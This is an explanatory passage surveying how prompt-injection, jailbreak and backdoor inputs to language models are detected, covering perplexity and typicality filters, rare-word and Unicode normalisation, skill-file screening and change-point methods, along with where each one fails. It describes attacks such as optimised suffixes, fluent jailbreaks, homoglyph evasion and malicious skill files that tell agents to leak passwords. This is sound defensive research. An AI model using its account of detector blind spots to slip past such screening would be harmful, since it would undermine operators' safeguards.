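In second-language writing, a missing article or an unusual preposition raises surprisal, while a small vocabulary and textbook phrases lower it. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. Many such detectors treat predictable text as machine-written, so the essays were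 probably too predictable. The rate fell to 11.6% after an AI revised the essays, possibly because the revision added less common words. A filter that looks for high perplexity would probably pass the original essays, though it might still flag a hurried message from one of the same writers.

A misspelling often breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces, but a single typo matters much less in longer text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, used GPT-2 to detect sentence pairs in which one word was misspelt. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.44, slightly worse than chance. The misspelt word affected perplexity less than ordinary variation between sentences did.

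Very short messages have erratic scores even if every word is common and correctly spelt. Suppose token surprisals are independent and have a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation of their average over n tokens is then 3/√n, which is 1.5 for 4 tokens and 0.3 for 100. A message whose average is one standard deviation above normal has its perplexity multiplied by about 4.5 if it has 4 tokens and 1.3 if it has 100. A threshold loose enough for 4-token messages is therefore much too loose for long ones.

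### Why likelihood is a poor test of belonging

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether a text is unlike a model's training data. A natural approach is to compute the text's likelihood, or its probability under the model, and treat a low value as a sign that the text is unlike that data. Perplexity is a version of this measure that adjusts for length.

The approach can fail badly even on very different inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model on small photographs of subjects such as dogs and trucks, then tested it on photographs of house numbers, which were not in its training data. The model gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than new photographs from the original collection, with an average surprisal of 2.39 bits per colour value against 3.46. This did not happen when they trained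 on house numbers and tested on the original kind of photograph. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) describes the failure as a particular problem when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data.

The closest equivalent in text is repetition. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on pairs of ordinary sentences, then tested it on pairs with "and true is true" added five times. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.20 at detecting the altered pairs, so the strange text scored as more normal than the ordinary text in about four out of five comparisons.

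*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the most likely outcomes need not be typical. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts. A typical result has about 10 tails, because although any particular sequence with 10 tails is much less likely than all heads, there are about 17 trillion such sequences.

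To turn this into a test, they compare an input's surprisal with the model's entropy H, the average surprisal of outcomes drawn from the model's own probabilities. An input is typical if

| average surprisal − H | ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin. For the coin, H is 0.325. A sequence with 10 tails has an average surprisal of exactly 0.325, and 100 heads has 0.105. In practice, Nalisnick and colleagues estimate H from the training data and set ε using other data of the same kind. Their test rejects inputs that are too predictable as well as inputs that are too surprising.

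This would catch "and true is true", but it could also flag more legitimate poetry. Suppose an operator's legitimate prompts have an average surprisal of 3 and the margin is 1.5, so the filter passes perplexities between about 4.5 and 90. Gray's line, with the invented figures above, has an average surprisal of 4.89 if the model doesn't know the poem and 0.64 if the model has memorised it. The test flags it in both cases, whereas a filter that flagged only high perplexity would pass the memorised line.

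A typicality test also can't detect attacks whose surprisal is similar to that of legitimate inputs. Nalisnick and colleagues show that their test can fail when everything typical of another data source is also typical of the model, which is more likely when the model's entropy is high. Users of a public chatbot write about almost anything, so the range of typical prompts is wide. The human-written jailbreaks of 2023, most of which had perplexities between 20 and 60, would fall well within that range.

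### Would a ratio of two models rescue a poem?

Another proposal is to compare two models, so that features which make a text hard for both of them cancel out. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed the idea while trying to recognise DNA from unfamiliar bacteria. They found that a sequence's likelihood depended heavily on how many of its letters were G or C, a general property that says little about whether the bacterium is a familiar one. They therefore trained a second model, the background model, on the same data after randomly replacing some of the letters. This destroyed the distinctive patterns but kept the general statistics. Their score is

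LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p is the original model and p₀ is the background model. A low score suggests that x is foreign. The ratio raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.755 on the DNA. It raised it from 0.089 to 0.994 on a test that asked a model trained on pictures of clothes to recognise handwritten digits as foreign.

*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, 2024) applies a similar ratio to text. It compares a general language model with a copy trained further on the kind of text the operator expects. Subtracting the copy's average surprisal from the general model's shows how much the extra training helped predict a given text. The table shows this difference for a little-known poem and some other prompts, using invented surprisals.

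| Prompt | General model | Copy trained on legitimate prompts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Poem, if the legitimate prompts included verse | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| Poem, if they did not | 5.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |
| Request with an optimised suffix | 9.5 | 9.6 | −0.1 |
| Jailbreak in fluent prose | 3.5 | 2.8 | 0.7 |

If the detector flags every score below 0, the poem passes the ratio test only when the legitimate prompts included verse. In that case the ratio is an improvement, because the poem passes despite a perplexity of about 150 under the general model. Without verse in those prompts, the poem scores lower than the gibberish suffix. The general model learned from plenty of poetry, and the extra training partly overwrote what it learned, whereas neither model can predict the suffix. Real surprisals could differ. The fluent jailbreak passes either way because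 both models predict it about as well as an ordinary request.

In *Characterizing Human-Likeness in AI Generated Poetry*, Biswas, Tabassum and colleagues (2026) tested Binoculars, a detector of AI-written text that divides a text's average surprisal by the surprisal that one model's predictions would cause another. Their dataset contained 1,513 poems by people and 4,457 by language models. Binoculars recognised 77.3% of the human poems as human, but only 35.4% of the poems it labelled as human were written by people. If it scored the whole dataset, it must have mistaken almost half of the machine-written poems for human ones. The test was about authorship rather than attacks, but the result suggests that using a ratio doesn't remove the difficulties of verse.

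An operator could instead recognise poems by their layout and treat them separately. Exempting them would be risky because researchers have found that verse can weaken models' refusals, and blocking them would reject legitimate poems.

### Differences of style and differences of meaning

Arora and colleagues offer a useful way to explain these failures. They divide the features of a text into those that matter for the task at hand, which they call semantic, and those that do not, which they call background. In a film review, the words that express praise or disgust are semantic, and the genre and level of formality are background. If the two sets of features are independent, then

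log p(text) = log p(semantic features) + log p

Perplexity responds to both style and meaning, so a large change in style can hide a small change in meaning. A classifier trained for the task should respond mainly to the semantic features. Arora and colleagues compared GPT-2's perplexity with the confidence of such a classifier, treating low confidence as a sign that a text was unlike the classifier's training data.

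| Familiar text | Foreign text | Main difference | AUROC, perplexity | AUROC, classifier's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Reviews of businesses | Style | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| News on five topics | News on 36 other topics | Meaning | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Encyclopedia entries in four categories | Entries in ten other categories | Meaning | 0.75 | 0.89 |

Perplexity separated restaurant and shop reviews from film reviews almost perfectly, even though the classifier could judge praise and criticism equally well in both. It was much weaker when the style stayed the same and the topic changed. The models tested were from 2019, but the reasoning should apply to newer ones. Perplexity is therefore better suited to detecting a harmless sonnet, which differs from everyday prompts mainly in style, than a jailbreak in fluent prose, which differs mainly in meaning.

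A newer approach tests whether a prompt's meaning is typical and ignores the probability of its words. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use three models that convert each prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Their detector compares a new prompt with its nearest neighbours among safe prompts and flags it if the pattern is unusual, so it needs no examples of attacks. They report that, when trained only on safe English prompts, it achieves an AUROC of 0.996 on code and varies by less than 2% across more than 14 languages.

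Those figures do not show that the detector passes harmless code or harmless messages in other languages. In each test, the harmful prompts came from a specialised dataset, such as one about code, while the safe prompts came from a general collection of instructions. A detector that flagged everything about programming could do very well on the code test. A fairer test would compare harmful and harmless prompts about code, or harmful and harmless poems. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer false alarms than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a set of prompts for measuring unnecessary refusals, which is better evidence that the detector can let unusual requests through.

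They also argue that adversarial prompts must deviate from natural language to work. Fluent jailbreaks contradict this if the deviation is in wording. A deviation in meaning is more plausible, but a novelist's question about poisons may also be unlike anything in a collection of safe prompts.

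## What can rare words, odd punctuation and invisible characters reveal?

Perplexity and its variants give one score to a whole text. Other detectors check for particular features, such as a rare word, a cluster of punctuation marks or an invisible character. As with a bigram filter, an operator can find the rule that flagged a message and change that rule. But most of these features also have ordinary uses, and correct spelling requires some of them.

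### Rare and out-of-place words

Early word-level detectors protected text classifiers, which sort texts into categories. In *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* (2020), Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues studied attacks that replace words in a film review with synonyms until a classifier mistakes praise for criticism, or the reverse. The substitutes were usually rarer than the words they replaced. In one attack on IMDb reviews, they were typically about a seventh as common, even excluding substitutes that never appeared in the classifier's training data.

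The detector tries to undo such changes. It finds each word that is rarer than a cutoff and swaps it for the most common word with a similar meaning, which turns the text x into x′. It flags x if

c(x) − c(x′) > γ

where c is the classifier's confidence in its original answer and γ is a threshold. In one example, the classifier had called an altered review negative with 56.3% confidence. The detector changed "impertinent" to "smart" and "odoriferous" to "sweet", and the classifier then called the review positive with 99.9% confidence. Its confidence in "negative" had fallen by about 56 percentage points.

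This detector does not flag text just for containing a rare word. Text with "knell" passes if replacing it with "bell" leaves the model's answer unchanged, so the method is less likely than a perplexity filter to flag poetry.

Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of unaltered reviews in a validation set. The false-positive rates on new data, 9.3% for IMDb and 11.4% for SST-2, a set of single sentences, therefore mostly reflect that choice. The detector caught 76% to 92% of attacks on IMDb and 57% to 75% on SST-2. The single sentences may have been harder because one word often decides whether a short text is positive, so replacing a rare word can change the model's answer even in unaltered text. Applying the method to a chatbot would need some adaptation, because a chatbot has no fixed set of answers to monitor.

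Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, used perplexity to find individual words. They were defending against backdoors, which an attacker creates by tampering with a model's training so that it misbehaves whenever a trigger appears in the input. Early triggers were often nonsense words dropped into ordinary sentences. ONION removes each word in turn and measures how much the sentence's GPT-2 perplexity falls:

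fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

Here p₀ is the perplexity of the whole sentence and pᵢ is its perplexity without word i. ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold, then passes the rest of the sentence to the classifier.

ONION scores a word by how much it raises perplexity, measured as a difference rather than a ratio. A word that doubles the perplexity scores 50 if the perplexity rises from 50 to 100, and 500 if it rises from 500 to 1,000. With a single threshold, ONION would probably delete more words from unusual text such as verse or code, where perplexity is often already high.

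On SST-2, ONION removed no words from 71.2% of clean sentences. It removed about 2.2 words on average from each of the others, mostly rare ones. In sentences that contained a trigger word, it removed the trigger 76% of the time, but only 56% of the words it removed were triggers. In one such sentence, about an actor's move from television to film, it deleted both the trigger and the word "screen".

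Qi and colleagues conclude that deleting normal words did little harm, because the classifier's overall accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. But in their breakdown, accuracy was 90.3% on clean sentences that lost no words and 81.7% on those that lost at least one (combining the other rows). Some of that gap may be because sentences with rare words are harder to classify anyway, and the rows don't quite average to the paper's overall figure. Deleting words would probably harm a chatbot more than a sentiment classifier, because a film review is still favourable without "screen", while a medical question may make no sense without the name of a rare drug.

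The method is also less effective against newer backdoors. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026) retested ONION and found that some triggers still worked almost every time after filtering.

### Phrases, syntax and changes of style

Some detectors count words and phrases. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) uses a vocabulary of up to 20,000 single words and pairs of adjacent words. Each gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the prompt and falls with its frequency across the whole collection. The detector also adds yes-or-no flags for explicit cues, such as wording that tells the model to disregard its rules or gives it a new role. These features are easy to inspect but don't capture context. Shire and Kim found instruction-override terms in 22.7% of 872 difficult but legitimate prompts.

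Syntax seems less useful as a sign of an attack. *Mood Matters* (2026) tested 16 language models and found that their refusals depended partly on the grammatical form of a harmful request. The models' internal activity still differed between harmful and harmless requests in every form, and more varied syntax in the training data made the models substantially more robust. This looks like a weakness to fix in the model rather than a feature to screen for, since honest users also phrase their questions in many grammatical forms.

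A change of style within a document may be better evidence. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector based on the observation that a prompt injection adds a second author to whatever the model is reading. The detector measures stylistic features in successive stretches of a document and looks for a sudden change. Because it compares each stretch with the rest of the same document, a text that is strange throughout, such as a whole page of Gray's verse, should pass.

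Adding this detector to 26 detectors based on text patterns raised F1 from 0.889 to 1.000 on an artificial benchmark, with no false positives on long harmless documents. The perfect score is hard to interpret without tests on real documents, many of which have several honest authors, such as email threads and reports that quote other reports. The detector doesn't classify inputs shorter than 100 tokens, because its measurements are too unstable at that length, so it can't help with most chat messages.

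### Punctuation at the end of a message

Optimised suffixes often contain a lot of punctuation and usually come at the end of a prompt. ZeroClaw, a program for running AI agents, has a filter that looks for this pattern without using a language model. The example settings on the filter's documentation page, *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)*, examine the last 72 characters of a message.

The filter sorts characters into six classes: lower-case letters, capitals, digits, spaces, punctuation and everything else. Only basic ASCII characters, roughly those on a US keyboard, count as letters, digits or punctuation. The filter then works like a bigram filter, with classes in place of words. It takes its counts from the earlier part of the message, adds 1 to each, and uses them to calculate the perplexity of the last 72 characters.

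The filter also calculates a symbol ratio, the number of punctuation marks in the window divided by the number of characters. With the example settings, it blocks a message if the perplexity is at least 16.5 and the symbol ratio is at least 0.25. It takes 18 punctuation marks to reach that ratio. A separate rule blocks any message whose window contains a long enough unbroken string that mixes letters, digits and at least two punctuation marks.

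The table shows these settings applied to three legitimate texts. Each text comes at the end of a longer message, and words without punctuation fill the rest of the window.

| Text | Length | Punctuation marks | Share of the text itself | Symbol ratio over 72 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command: `grep -rn "TODO" ./src --include="*.py" > todo_list.txt` | 54 | 15 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| Regular expression for a date: `^(\d{4})-(\d{2})-(\d{2})$` | 25 | 19 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
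| Emily Dickinson, with printed dashes: "I heard a Fly buzz – when I died –" | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same line, typed with hyphens | 34 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The shell command, which searches a program's files for notes marked "TODO", stays under the limit only because the window also includes ordinary words. Dickinson's printed dashes don't count toward the limit because they are not ASCII characters, and her line would be far below it even if hyphens replaced them. Most writing in Hindi or Persian is also far below the limit, because its letters and many of its punctuation marks fall into the class for everything else.

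The regular expression exceeds the limit, but its perplexity is too low for the other half of the condition. If the message opens with 60 words of prose containing five punctuation marks, each followed by a space, a punctuation mark has a probability of (0 + 1) / (5 + 6), or 1 in 11, of being followed by another. For a lower-case letter, the probability of being followed by another is about 0.8. Over the whole window, the perplexity is between 3 and 4 for both the command and the regular expression. An opening ten times as long would raise it to only about 5 or 6.

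The filter still blocks the regular expression, because the expression is an unbroken string of letters, digits and punctuation. By the same rule, ZeroClaw's published code would block a long message that ends with the file name "report_v2.docx" or the address "maria.lopez84@example.com". These false positives seem likely to matter more than any from poetry.

The documentation advises operators to raise the symbol-ratio limit if the filter blocks technical strings. That can't help with the file name, because the limit doesn't apply to the rule for mixed strings, which has no setting of its own. The filter is off by default, and ZeroClaw advises leaving it off unless an operator needs it. When the filter blocks a message, the sender sees the scores and thresholds and can work out why. The code's tests check that one ordinary sentence passes, which is not enough to estimate a false-positive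 rate. *Module perplexity*, the documentation for a similar filter in other agent software, describes the same two measures but gives no thresholds or error rates.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

The Unicode standard gives each character in the world's writing systems its own number. The Latin letter "a" and the Cyrillic letter "а" look identical but have different numbers, so a language model receives them as different tokens. Such look-alikes are called homoglyphs or confusables. Zero-width characters take up no space on the screen. *DetectRL-X* (2026) lists four: the zero-width space, the zero-width non-joiner, the zero-width joiner and the word joiner.

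Look-alikes and zero-width characters can disguise a word from a detector while a human reader sees nothing wrong. They seem at first like excellent evidence of an attack, because few people would type a Cyrillic letter in the middle of an English word. Much depends on the language, though:

- In Persian, a zero-width non-joiner separates parts of a word that belong together but should not connect. The verb *mi-khāham* ("I want") has one after *mi*.
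- In Indic scripts, joiners and non-joiners control whether neighbouring consonants merge into a single shape. The standard Sinhala spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains a zero-width joiner.
- Many emoji are sequences held together by joiners. The emoji for a woman who works in technology is a woman, a joiner and a laptop.
- Mathematicians use special letters such as ℝ, the symbol for the real numbers, and mix Greek letters with Latin ones.

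People also send hidden characters without knowing it. *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods* (2025) examines programs that use look-alike and zero-width characters to mark where a text came from. Anyone who pastes a marked passage into a chatbot also pastes the mark. *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) found that writing systems differ in how much room they have for such marks, so a rule that works well for English may not work well for other languages.

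Unicode's security standard, UTS #39, mainly covers names, such as user names that imitate someone else's. It provides a list of confusable characters and a way to reduce each name to a "skeleton", in which similar characters become the same, so two names with the same skeleton are easy to confuse. The skeleton is meant only for comparison, not to replace the original text. The standard also describes how to check whether a name mixes writing systems. Mixing is more suspicious within a single word than across a whole message, since someone asking about Microsoft Excel in Russian has a good reason to use both Cyrillic and Latin letters.

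### Blocking or normalising

An operator who finds suspicious characters can block the message or normalise it, converting it to a standard form before it reaches the detector or the model. Blocking every message with a zero-width character would reject a large share of correctly spelt Persian. Normalising lets the message through but can change its meaning.

*Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode's four standard forms are based on two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters should always look the same. For example, "é" can be stored as one character or as "e" plus an accent. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that share an abstract meaning but may look different, such as "²" and "2". NFKC, one of the four forms, removes both kinds of difference.

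NFKC does not replace a Cyrillic "а" with a Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as separate letters rather than versions of the same one. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a look-alike attack on a detector of AI-written text. The attack succeeded 41% of the time with or without NFKC, but only 2% of the time after the original letters were restored using a table of confusable characters.

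*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) combined the steps, again for detectors of AI-written text. It removed zero-width characters, replaced look-alike characters using a table of 47 pairs, and then applied NFKC. This exactly restored 97% of the documents with inserted zero-width characters. One detector wrongly labelled 98.5% of human texts as AI-written when they contained zero-width characters, and cleaning brought the rate back down to 1.0%. The paper reasonably concludes that many such attacks were reported as successful only because nobody cleaned the text first.

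Unicode's full list of confusables removed 98.0% of the substituted characters, compared with 61.8% for the 47 pairs, but it failed to restore detection. It also made four of the nine detectors wrongly flag unaltered human text more often. This is probably because the full list merges characters that ordinary English needs to keep apart, such as the capital "I", the digit "1" and the lower-case "l". Merging them garbles a paragraph, although it works for comparing two user names.

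Even careful normalisation destroys some legitimate distinctions.

| Legitimate text | Normalising step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x² (x squared) | NFKC | x2, which could mean twice x or the second of several variables |
| ℝ (the real numbers) | NFKC | R, which could be any variable |
| Persian *mi-khāham* | Remove zero-width characters | The two parts run together, a spelling mistake |
| Emoji of a woman working in technology | Remove zero-width characters | Separate emoji of a woman and a laptop |
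| Russian "мама" ("mum") | Replace Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters | A word that looks the same but mixes two alphabets |

In the Russian example, a table designed to clean English text produces the mixture of alphabets it was meant to remove. An operator could avoid this by replacing look-alikes only in words whose other letters are Latin. A similar rule is possible for zero-width characters, because a non-joiner between two Persian letters is normal, while several in the middle of an English word are hard to explain.

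The operator could instead normalise only a copy of the message for the detector. The model then receives the mathematician's x² intact, but also any hidden characters that the detector fails to flag. The operator could also compare the detector's scores for the original and the copy. A large difference would suggest that the unusual characters were hiding something, much as Mozes and colleagues looked for a change after replacing rare words. Removing the joiner from a Persian verb should usually make little difference to the score.

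### Rules as a first stage

An explicit rule can produce many false positives and still be useful if something else makes the final decision. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *SkillGate* to screen skill files, which are documents that explain to a coding agent how to do a particular task. A malicious one might tell the agent to send the user's passwords to a stranger.

SkillGate first searches each file for 530 patterns, including clusters of zero-width characters and commands that decode hidden text. If no pattern matches, the file passes. Otherwise, SkillGate extracts up to 20 passages, each containing a match and 500 characters of context on either side. It sends these passages, up to a length limit, to a language model, which judges whether the file is safe, suspicious or malicious.

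The test used 1,500 real, legitimate skill files and 150 malicious ones that researchers had written by hand.

| Method | Malicious files caught | Legitimate files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns alone | 90.0% | 27.1% (406 files) |
| Patterns, then a language model | 76.9% | 1.13% (about 17 files) |

The language model therefore cleared nearly all of the false positives, but it also led to about 20 more missed attacks. The figure of 17 is an average of three runs, which flagged 7, 24 and 20 legitimate files. The detector flagged about seven files every time and the others only in some runs, so the false-positive rate of 1.13% is less certain than it looks. Only about three of the 17 were rated severe enough for an operator to block outright rather than set aside for review.

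Most of the false positives contained base64, a common way to write images, keys and other data as a string of ordinary characters. Programmers often include it in documentation to show what a program sends or receives. An attacker can also use it to hide a command, and the surrounding text doesn't always make clear whether it is an example or an attack. Some of the attacks that SkillGate still missed used zero-width characters, even though it has a pattern for detecting them.

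Invisible characters caused few false positives in a wider comparison of skill-file detectors. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) examined 2,790 findings that had led detectors to block legitimate files. Only 20 concerned hidden or obfuscated content. Four of those were zero-width spaces with no hidden message, and 16 were ordinary text or commands that the detectors had mistaken for concealment. Another 1,016 findings concerned access to passwords, settings and other local data, which the detectors often flagged without considering whether the file needed that access for its task.

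Two detectors in the comparison relied only on rules. One caught 85.1% of malicious files but flagged 50.4% of legitimate ones, while the other caught only 7.4% of malicious files but flagged no legitimate ones. The low number of false positives from invisible characters may also be specific to skill files, which are probably mostly English and code. A public chatbot with many Persian or Sinhala users would receive far more zero-width characters in legitimate messages.

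## Does it help to look at where in a prompt the surprise falls?

Averaging surprise over a whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. Suppose a user pastes a document of 980 tokens with a perplexity of 20, followed by an optimised suffix of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. The whole prompt has a perplexity of only about 23. Some detectors therefore score a prompt in short stretches, or token by token, to find a part that stands out.

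### Perplexity in windows

A windowed filter splits a prompt into windows of equal length, calculates the perplexity of each and flags the prompt if any exceeds a threshold. In the example above, a window inside the suffix would have a perplexity of about 25,000.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a filter that measures perplexity in windows of 10 tokens on requests with optimised suffixes of 20 tokens. Each of five chat models from 2023 scored its own prompts. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any window in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. The filter therefore passes all of those requests by design and relies on the model to refuse them.

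The windowed filter caught practically every attack on all five models. So did a whole-prompt filter, apart from 1% of the attacks on one model. Jain and colleagues then ran both filters on ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval collection.

| Model | Ordinary prompts flagged, whole prompt | Ordinary prompts flagged, windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-Instruct | 2.7% | 3.9% |
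| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-Chat | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

In this experiment, windows produced more false positives on average and caught almost no additional attacks. The requests were short, so a suffix of 20 tokens was enough to raise the perplexity of the whole prompt. Windows should help more with long prompts. Calibrating on AdvBench probably also raised the false-positive rate, because its requests are short English sentences in a similar style. An instruction that contains code or a list of names can easily have higher perplexity than any of them. Jain and colleagues conclude that rejecting about one ordinary prompt in ten would be untenable, and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences.

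The best window length depends on the attack. A window much longer than the suffix averages the suffix with ordinary text, while a very short one reacts to single rare words. Jain and colleagues tested suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens and got the best average results with a 10-token window. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that a 20-token window worked best for emails. At that length, the filter caught 81% of gibberish attacks without flagging any legitimate emails in the test, and 90.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. It did poorly on attacks that people could read.

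Long documents are also more likely to be flagged by mistake, because each additional window is another chance of a false positive. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), which uses a trained classifier instead of perplexity, scores overlapping windows of 15 words and takes the highest score. A 2,000-word document has 398 such windows. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, the detector would flag 98% of legitimate documents of that length. The real figure would be lower because overlapping windows tend to have similar scores, but an operator would still need a much stricter threshold for each window than for a whole document.

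Longer windows give a detector fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but the attack makes up a smaller share of each window. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injections in long documents, split its documents into segments of different sizes. As the segments grew, most detectors missed more attacks and flagged fewer legitimate texts, and no detector balanced the two kinds of error well.

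Fluent attacks may not cause a peak in surprise. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) compared 21 prompts before and after an attack that searches for readable text. The attack raised the peak perplexity in only 2 prompts but the average in 9. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some attacks add a little surprise to many tokens, which a detector could catch only by summing small deviations.

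### Runs of improbable tokens

A rare word in ordinary prose is usually surrounded by predictable ones, whereas in an optimised suffix, improbable tokens come one after another. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference to label each token as normal or as part of an attack.

They assume that normal tokens follow the predictions of a language model and that an attack draws its tokens at random from all N printable ones. The detector then chooses the labels with the lowest total cost:

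- A token labelled normal costs its surprisal.
- A token labelled as part of an attack costs log N + μ, where μ sets how readily the detector suspects an attack.
- Each switch between the two labels along the prompt costs λ.

The detector judges every token separately when λ is 0 and gives the whole prompt a single label when λ is very large, much as a whole-prompt perplexity filter does.

Hu and colleagues used λ = 20 and μ = −1 by default. If there are 50,000 printable tokens, each token labelled as part of an attack carries a penalty of about 9.8. Labelling a single token in the middle of a prompt as an attack takes two switches, so the token's surprisal would have to exceed 49.8, a probability below about one in 10²¹. A run of ten tokens at the end takes only one switch, so the detector labels it as an attack if its average surprisal exceeds 11.8.

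With these settings, the detector would pass much of the legitimate text that a perplexity filter wrongly flags. A commit hash with a perplexity of 4,096 has a surprisal of 8.3 per token, so the detector would pass it at any length, while a perplexity threshold of 1,000 would flag it. A poor scoring model could give the hash a higher surprisal. Fluent attacks would also pass, because their surprisal is far below 9.8 for most tokens.

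A second version of the method calculates the probability that each token belongs to an attack, and the probability that the prompt contains no attack. For one plain request, the probability of no attack was 0.99997, and it fell to about 10⁻²⁷ when an optimised suffix was added. A sentence from a research paper that describes such attacks scored 0.99996, so mentioning the subject did not trigger the detector.

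Both versions perfectly separated 107 requests with suffixes from 107 without, even with the smallest GPT-2 as the scoring model. They were slightly less accurate at locating the suffix within a request. With the default settings, the version that only assigns labels found 98% of the suffix tokens, but 11% of the tokens it labelled as an attack belonged to the request. Larger models from 2023 located the suffix almost exactly.

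The perfect score is weak evidence about how the detector handles unusual legitimate text, because the 107 prompts without suffixes were plain English requests from the same source as the rest and included no poems, logs or programs. Even for plain requests, a detector with a false-positive rate of nearly 3% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of the 107.

An operator who knows which tokens look suspicious can replace them instead of blocking the whole prompt. *GuardNet* (2025), a trained detector, replaces the tokens it flags with a neutral placeholder and passes the rest to the model. This could remove an adversarial suffix and leave the question intact, but a false positive would leave gaps in a user's poem or code.

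### A running total of uncertainty

Alshaalan and Rodrigues designed their change-point detector for suffixes that are too fluent to produce obvious runs of improbable tokens. It looks for the point where a series of entropies shifts to a new level.

Here, entropy is the average surprisal that the model expects from the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. After "Thank you for your", the entropy is fairly low because a few words are much more likely than the rest. If the next word is "trombone", its surprisal is very high, but the entropy before it was still low. The entropy probably rises afterwards, since the model has little idea how such a sentence continues.

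The detector first computes a baseline from the entropies in the operator's system prompt, which precedes every user's message. It finds their median m, measures how far each entropy is from m, and multiplies the median of these distances by 1.4826 to get the spread s. That factor makes s equal to the standard deviation when the values follow a bell curve. For example, if the entropies are 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 6.0, then m = 2.0, the median distance is 0.5 and s = 0.74. The outlier of 6.0 has little effect on m and s, whereas it would raise an ordinary average to 2.6.

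Each token of the user's message then gets a standardised score:

Z = (H − m) / s

A score of 1 means that the entropy is one spread above the baseline. The detector adds up these scores but never lets the total fall below zero. After token t, the total is

W(t) = max(0, W(t − 1) + Z(t) − k)

where W(0) = 0 and the slack k is an amount that the detector subtracts at every step. The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold h. To estimate where the attack began, the detector goes back to the last time W was zero and picks the next token.

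The table works through eight invented scores with k = 0 and h = 4.

| Token | Score Z | Calculation | Total W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0 + 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | −0.9 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, so reset | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 + 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −2.8 | 2.5 − 2.8 = −0.3, so reset | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0 + 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 1.2 + 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 2.1 + 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 3.5 + 1.1 | 4.6 (alarm) |

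The detector raises the alarm at token 8 and puts the onset at token 5. A detector that looked for the highest score would have flagged token 3 instead. Token 3 doesn't trigger the alarm here because the next token cancels out its effect on the running total, whereas four moderately high scores in a row push the total high enough.

The result depends heavily on the slack, k. With k = 0.5, the total for the same scores ends at 2.6 and there is no alarm. With k = −0.5, the alarm comes at token 6, but the total never returns to zero, so the detector puts the onset at token 1. In this example, the more sensitive setting raises the alarm earlier but fails to locate the onset.

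### Results when average perplexity is no help

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on their 1,012 attacks and 1,012 legitimate prompts with matched perplexities. For each model, the window results use whichever of five lengths, from 1 to 20 tokens, gave the best F1.

| Model (2023–2024) | AUROC, whole-prompt perplexity | F1, best window | F1, change-point | AUROC, best window | AUROC, change-point |
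|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
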